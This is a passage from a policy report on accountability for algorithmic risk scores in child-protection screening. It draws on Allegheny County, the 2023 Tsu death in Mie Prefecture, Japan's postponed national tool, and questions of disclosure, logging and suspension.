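| US disability law | Settled: no decisions based on stereotypes. Open: use of treatment records | Same | Same, with a stronger case for the parent | Same as level 3 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Outside, if staff really decide | Open; depends on how closely staff follow the score | Probably needs an authorising law; open | Same as level 3 |
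| UK rules | Outside the automated-decision rules, if staff really decide | Open; depends on meaningful human involvement | Safeguards, plus legal authority if health data is used; open | Same, and "reasonable cause" is doubtful |
| Article 8 of the European Convention | Needs a clear legal basis and proportionate use | Same | Same; open | Weakest position after SyRI; open |
| EU AI Act | Open whether investigations count as high-risk | Same | Same | Same, with more risk of breaking the social-scoring ban |

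A legislature could remove some of these obstacles by authorising a score to trigger an investigation and specifying the data, the safeguards and the response, but the constitutional limits on entering a home and the human-rights requirement that the interference be proportionate would still apply. It would also have to publicly defend a rule that sends investigators to families because of a score, which Denmark's government chose not to do.

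## Who is answerable when a flag is wrong?

A wrong flag can lead to an investigation that is lawful but needless, and the family will want to know who is responsible. At least four people could be: the developer who built the model, the official who chose the score at which it flags a family, the supervisor who could have stopped the visit, and the caseworker who made it. A fair answer depends on what each of them controlled and could have known at the time.

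### A needless investigation

In a hypothetical case, a neighbour complains about shouting in the flat next door, where a mother lives with her four-year-old. Her former partner moved out six years ago, but the county's database still shows him living there and includes his old jail record. The family scores 19, the software opens an investigation by default, and the caseworker finds a healthy child.

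| Person | What they controlled | What they could have known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Which records count, for how long, and how the program finds them | How often the model's flags are wrong, and that household lists go out of date |
| Official | The threshold, the response, and whether staff can override it | Roughly how many needless visits the threshold would cause each year |
| Supervisor | Whether this visit went ahead | What the neighbour alleged, and that the partner had left, if she had time to check |
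| Caseworker | How she carried out the visit and how soon she recommended closing the case | That the allegation was weak, but not why the county had sent her |

The caseworker is the least responsible for a wrong flag, as long as she doesn't prolong the case unnecessarily. The supervisor's responsibility depends on whether she had a real chance to check the flag.

The developer is answerable mainly for errors that nobody else could see. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes several. For example, some of the tool's calculations searched the county's final data tables, but during a call the information was still in temporary ones. The developers had built the model on finished records of old cases, where this problem did not arise. A supervisor looking at a score could not have discovered these errors. The department concedes that its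 early quality checks were also inadequate, so it shares the responsibility.

### A trigger moves the decision to the threshold

When a person decides whether to investigate, a mistake concerns one family. When a score decides, the official who set the threshold has made the decision for thousands of families in advance, and can estimate how many of them will get a needless visit:

needless investigations = referred children × share flagged × (1 − positive predictive value)

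The invented flag used earlier to explain false alarms would wrongly flag 10,000 × 10% × 65%, or 650 children. The official can't know in advance which children they will be. One false alarm doesn't show that the official did anything wrong, because the rule was expected to produce hundreds. The official has to justify the 650 and check each year whether the real number is higher.

Allegheny's department wrote that it set its first "mandatory" threshold to capture as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible. That aim cannot justify a particular threshold, because a lower one always captures more children. Something else, probably workload, must have kept the department from setting it lower.

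Mie Prefecture in Japan was more candid about which mistakes it would accept. After two babies died in 2012, it settled its policy before designing a risk assessment. According to its slides *On the Introduction of a Child Abuse Support System Using AI in Mie Prefecture*, staff could accept taking a child into custody and later finding it unnecessary, but not a child dying because they had been unsure and left the child at home. Many parents would object to that policy because temporary custody separates a child from the family, but they would know what the policy was and who had set it.

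Officials also need to take responsibility for choices that look technical, such as showing only the highest-scoring child's result. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* treats that choice as a policy decision. Even if a developer proposed it, a named official should approve and be able to defend it.

An agency can also use a fixed rule as an excuse. *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) describes Katie Valdez, who is suing New York City over more than a year of repeated visits in which caseworkers searched her children's bodies for signs of abuse. Her former partner pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. She says staff knew the reports were false and kept coming. The agency replied that state law requires investigators to check the home after every report, even one that might be fake. Her case did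 not involve an algorithm, but an agency with an automatic trigger could give the same reply, though the excuse would be weaker if the agency had written the rule itself.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

An agency can keep a person in the process without giving that person much control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

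For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of child protection. Several feared that workers who disagreed with a model would face more blame. One worker imagined the questions after a child's death: "this tool told you that this family needed X, Y, Z". A worker with that fear has a good reason to follow every high score, even if the rules let her override it.

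Allegheny's 2019 answers show how an agency can pressure supervisors to agree with a score while denying that it does. The department wrote that the tool did not dictate decisions in any way and that supervisors had full discretion. But it later wrote in the same document that its defaults had produced little extra agreement with the model, and that it was considering "a stronger approach to achieve more concurrence". An agency that pushes supervisors to agree with a score can't fairly hold them solely responsible for agreeing when the score is wrong.

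The department also knew why supervisors disagreed. Many of the flagged children were older, and the allegations about them didn't seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. Hospital data suggested that these children did face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, so the department considered offering them other services. An official who knows this and still lets the score trigger investigations is more responsible for the needless visits than the supervisor who does not stop them.

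Supervisors in Allegheny have overridden a substantial share of the high-risk defaults, so they keep some responsibility for the ones they accept. It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible if she had the caller's account, the reasons for the score, enough time to read both, and no cause to fear punishment for disagreeing; otherwise, her approval was largely a formality.

### The death of a four-year-old in Tsu

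A low score can do harm by discouraging staff from acting. The best-known example is from Japan, where a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, Mie Prefecture, in May 2023 and police arrested her mother. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture had decided against taking the girl into temporary custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". The governor replied that the figures were "only for reference", according to Fox News.

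The official inquiry, by Mie Prefecture's child-death review committee (2024), concluded instead that staff had made almost no use of the AI result when they decided. The result normally arrived the next day, and login records showed no sign that the caseworker or a supervisor had looked at it on the day of the decision.

According to *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025), the girl's nursery reported bruises in February 2022, and the child consultation centre, the local child-protection office, decided to leave her at home. The next day, the tool produced a figure of 39%. Nobody had updated that figure when she died more than a year later. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the AI became a scapegoat, which drew attention away from the people who made the decision.

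The 39% figure meant that staff had taken children into custody in 39% of similar past cases, not that the child had a 39% chance of being harmed. That rate could be low because the children were fairly safe, or because there was nowhere to put them. The two centres' shelters in Mie had 35 places in total, and Kishimoto and Kudo write that a lack of space often prevents custody even when the risk score is high. The developer and the prefecture could have known that staff might misread such a figure.

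The people who handled the case had much more direct evidence. The nursery had reported bruises on both of the girl's cheeks and ears, and the girl had said that her mother squeezed and hit her. Staff spoke to the mother at the front door and did not look at the places where she said the injuries had happened. On the risk form, they ticked "no" for things they had not checked. The tool used the form to find similar cases, so the unchecked answers may well have lowered the 39%. The caseworker controlled the answers, and a supervisor could have asked how she knew they were correct.

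Managers had further chances to act. A planned home visit lapsed when the caseworker changed in April 2022. The girl stopped attending nursery that July, and the nursery asked the centre to visit. The committee found that the centre had enough information by December at the latest to see that the danger had grown, yet it took no steps towards a visit until the following May. The committee also found that her weight had hardly risen in about a year, a possible sign of neglect that nobody acted on.

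The committee's stated aim was to prevent another death, not to blame individuals. That may have helped staff speak openly, but it also means the report does not settle what any one person should answer for. The committee recommended making better use of AI, and the prefecture told staff to check the AI rating consistently. This is an odd lesson to draw from the case, because seeing the 39% rating on the day would probably have reassured staff. The head of the centre later said the figure had not seemed out of place.

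The Tsu case therefore doesn't show that a low score caused a death. A low score could more easily cause one under a rule like the one in Northampton County's earlier trial, which let a low score replace the supervisor's review. If a child then came to harm, the screener would have made the only human judgement, and the officials who had removed the supervisor's review would bear the main responsibility.

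### Japan's national tool

Japan's government spent about ¥1 billion developing a national tool to help staff decide on temporary custody. Developers trained it on about 5,000 records, and staff had to answer 91 questions about each child to get a score from 0 to 100. In 2024, centres in ten local governments tried it on 100 past cases. Senior staff thought the score was too low in 41 cases, too high in 13, and covered too wide a range to be useful in 8.

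Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed the release of an AI tool to detect child abuse. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, reports that the tool was incorrect in about 60% of cases, but this means that senior staff doubted the score in 62 of the 100 cases. Nobody established what should have happened to those children, so some of the doubts may have been wrong. Still, scores that looked too low outnumbered those that looked too high by three to one, which is alarming in a tool meant to protect children.

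Part of the fault lay in the form's questions. Staff could record that a child had an injury but not how serious it was, and an agency official said the form left out important items such as weight loss, the kind of sign staff had overlooked in Tsu. The developers and the officials who approved the design could have discovered these gaps by asking caseworkers before the tool was built.

The agency turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews, and it hopes to build a tool later that learns from written notes. The Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) invites bids to introduce "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" under a contract that runs to March 2027. The notice does not specify whether these tools will score risk.

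### What parents and staff asked for

Of the 32 workshop participants who answered the survey by Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. The researchers note that participants did not ask for "greater transparency", the usual remedy for distrust of an algorithm. They wanted power over the tools, including:

- strict rules on what agencies may use the data and models for
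- evaluation before launch and regularly afterwards, especially for racial bias
- a say for affected families in decisions about policy and technology
- no full automation of child-protection decisions
- data on the agency's own workers and services, so that people can judge the agency as well as the family

The last request concerns how to interpret a family's record. One participant, who had grown up in foster care and now ran a private agency, said that six open cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times. A model would normally count those cases against the parents.

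Some participants thought a model with the right data could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. One pointed out that letting workers override the model might bring their bias back in. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and a parents' organisation, and they spoke to few people who had been in foster care and to no children. The survey therefore can't show how common these views are, and it includes almost nothing from the people a missed flag would hurt most. The requests are still useful because parents and staff often agreed on them.

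### Telling the family, and giving reasons

A parent can't challenge a flag she doesn't know about. New York City's child-protection agency doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when its model flags a case, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said the documents the group receives from the agency give no hint that the tool was used.

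Youth Today reports that Allegheny officials would not disclose any score in the Hackneys' case, so the Hackneys could not question it while they were fighting to regain custody of their daughter. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reports that Oregon did not share scores from its tool either, but that Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing one, planned to. A manager there called it "unethical not to share the score with families".

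Allegheny County reasonably hides the score from investigators and courts so that it doesn't bias them, and a score given to parents could end up in a court file. But the county could give the score to the parents or their lawyer and bar its own staff from using it as evidence. If the county fears that this would disrupt an investigation, it could wait until the investigation closes.

A mother who learns only that she scored 19 has nothing to dispute, but if she learns that her former partner's jail record raised the score, she can reply that he left six years ago. The second version of Allegheny's model is a weighted sum of facts, so the county could calculate how much each one contributed. It would have to group similar facts first, because many of the model's variables contain nearly the same information.

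A parent might object that a fact behind the flag is false, or that it is true but no longer matters. An agency can deal with a false fact by correcting the record. But a parent can't correct an accurate record of a night in jail, so somebody needs the power to disregard it if it no longer matters. Statisticians from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group who worked on the ACLU audit wrote that some of Allegheny's predictors "offer no means of recourse for families marked by these indicators" (HRDAG, 2023).

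### Correcting the record

Pennsylvania requires agencies to delete unfounded reports after about a year and four months and many founded ones after about five years and four months, after which Allegheny's tool can no longer use them. The department recalculates scores as the data change, so a high score is not permanent. But a family may wait years for a report to be deleted, and the audited version's rule about jail records had no time limit.

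Correcting the original record isn't always enough. When faulty queries distorted scores in the tool's first year, a parent who had checked her own file would have found nothing wrong. She would have needed to see the values the model used.

After a needless visit, the agency also needs to keep the record of that visit from raising the family's next risk score. It could leave out of the calculation any investigation that a wrong flag started, at least when the investigator found nothing to worry about. Staff should still be able to read the file, because some of those children may later prove to have been in danger.

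### Logs and outside checks

Without the login records in Mie, the committee would have had only people's memories to rely on in establishing whether anyone had looked at the AI result.

Allegheny documents and reviews overrides, produces monthly quality reports and lets staff report scores that look wrong. But a log of overrides can't show whether supervisors thought about the case before accepting a default. It would be more useful to record what each supervisor opened before deciding, and to review a random sample of the flags they accepted.

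A log should also show when a call is left waiting. In late 2017, overwhelmed screeners in Allegheny began sorting calls by how serious they seemed before running the tool. Some of the calls they considered minor turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the department admitted that "we were lucky to catch the issue at all". It has since begun tracking how long each call waits. The people responsible for staffing and monitoring the hotline are more answerable for the delays than the screeners who sorted the calls.

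Allegheny has also paid for more outside scrutiny than most agencies. Its first two evaluations cost $405,424, about a third of the tool's initial budget of nearly $1.2 million. The county chose and paid both evaluators, which limits their independence, but it published unflattering results and gave data to researchers who criticised the tool. The county lists these evaluations and an ethics review on its current web page, but mentions no way for a family to learn or contest its score. According to Defector, New York City's agency maintains that public oversight is unnecessary because its algorithms only choose cases for staff to review. Algorithms used this way need less oversight than an automatic trigger, but they still need some.

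An audit of averages can't replace an individual appeal. One workshop participant pointed out that a tool might narrow racial gaps overall while doing more harm to particular families.

### The power to switch it off

Somebody outside the team that runs a tool needs the authority to suspend it. Kishimoto and Kudo argue that governments should decide in advance what would make them end a project. They write that officials in Japan work under an assumption that the government does not make mistakes, and that ending a project can damage the career of the person in charge. Staff may therefore keep using a tool after noticing that it doesn't work.

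A county could agree to suspend a trigger if the share of correct flags fell below a stated level, or if a data source changed without a new test. Allegheny had the second problem when its records began classifying mental health diagnoses differently and some inputs no longer matched the data used to build the model. At the time, analysts had to spot such changes by hand, though the department was developing automatic alerts.

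Suspending an advisory score is easy because staff are already making the decisions. An agency that has let a score trigger investigations for years may no longer have enough staff who know how to screen a referral without one. Unless it keeps some staff trained to do this, it will have little practical ability to suspend the tool, even though it has the authority.

### Recording flags without acting on them

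Running the trigger silently lets an agency find many errors before any family gets a visit. The software scores each new referral and records what it would have done, while staff decide as usual without seeing the result. Japan's simpler test, on 100 past cases, was enough to stop a national launch.

Testing on old cases can't reveal every problem, however. Before launch, Allegheny used historical records to check that its live system gave the same scores as the researchers' version, but those records were already complete. Scoring real calls for a few weeks without showing caseworkers the scores would probably have exposed the calculations that searched the wrong tables.

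A longer trial could show how often the flags are right. At Allegheny's pace, three months would produce nearly 1,300 high-risk flags. If about half were correct, the county could estimate that share to within about three percentage points, or slightly more because siblings tend to have similar outcomes. The county would still have to wait months or years for the outcomes, and it would not learn whether an investigation would have helped the children whom staff screened out.

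The objection that stopped New Zealand's trial is weaker here, because someone has reported each of these families and staff make the same decisions they would have made without the tool, but it still applies. If a flagged child dies during the trial, the agency will have a record of a warning that it chose not to read. The official who approved the trial would have to answer for that choice, so the reasons for it, and any rule for disclosing scores during the trial, should be in writing before the first call.
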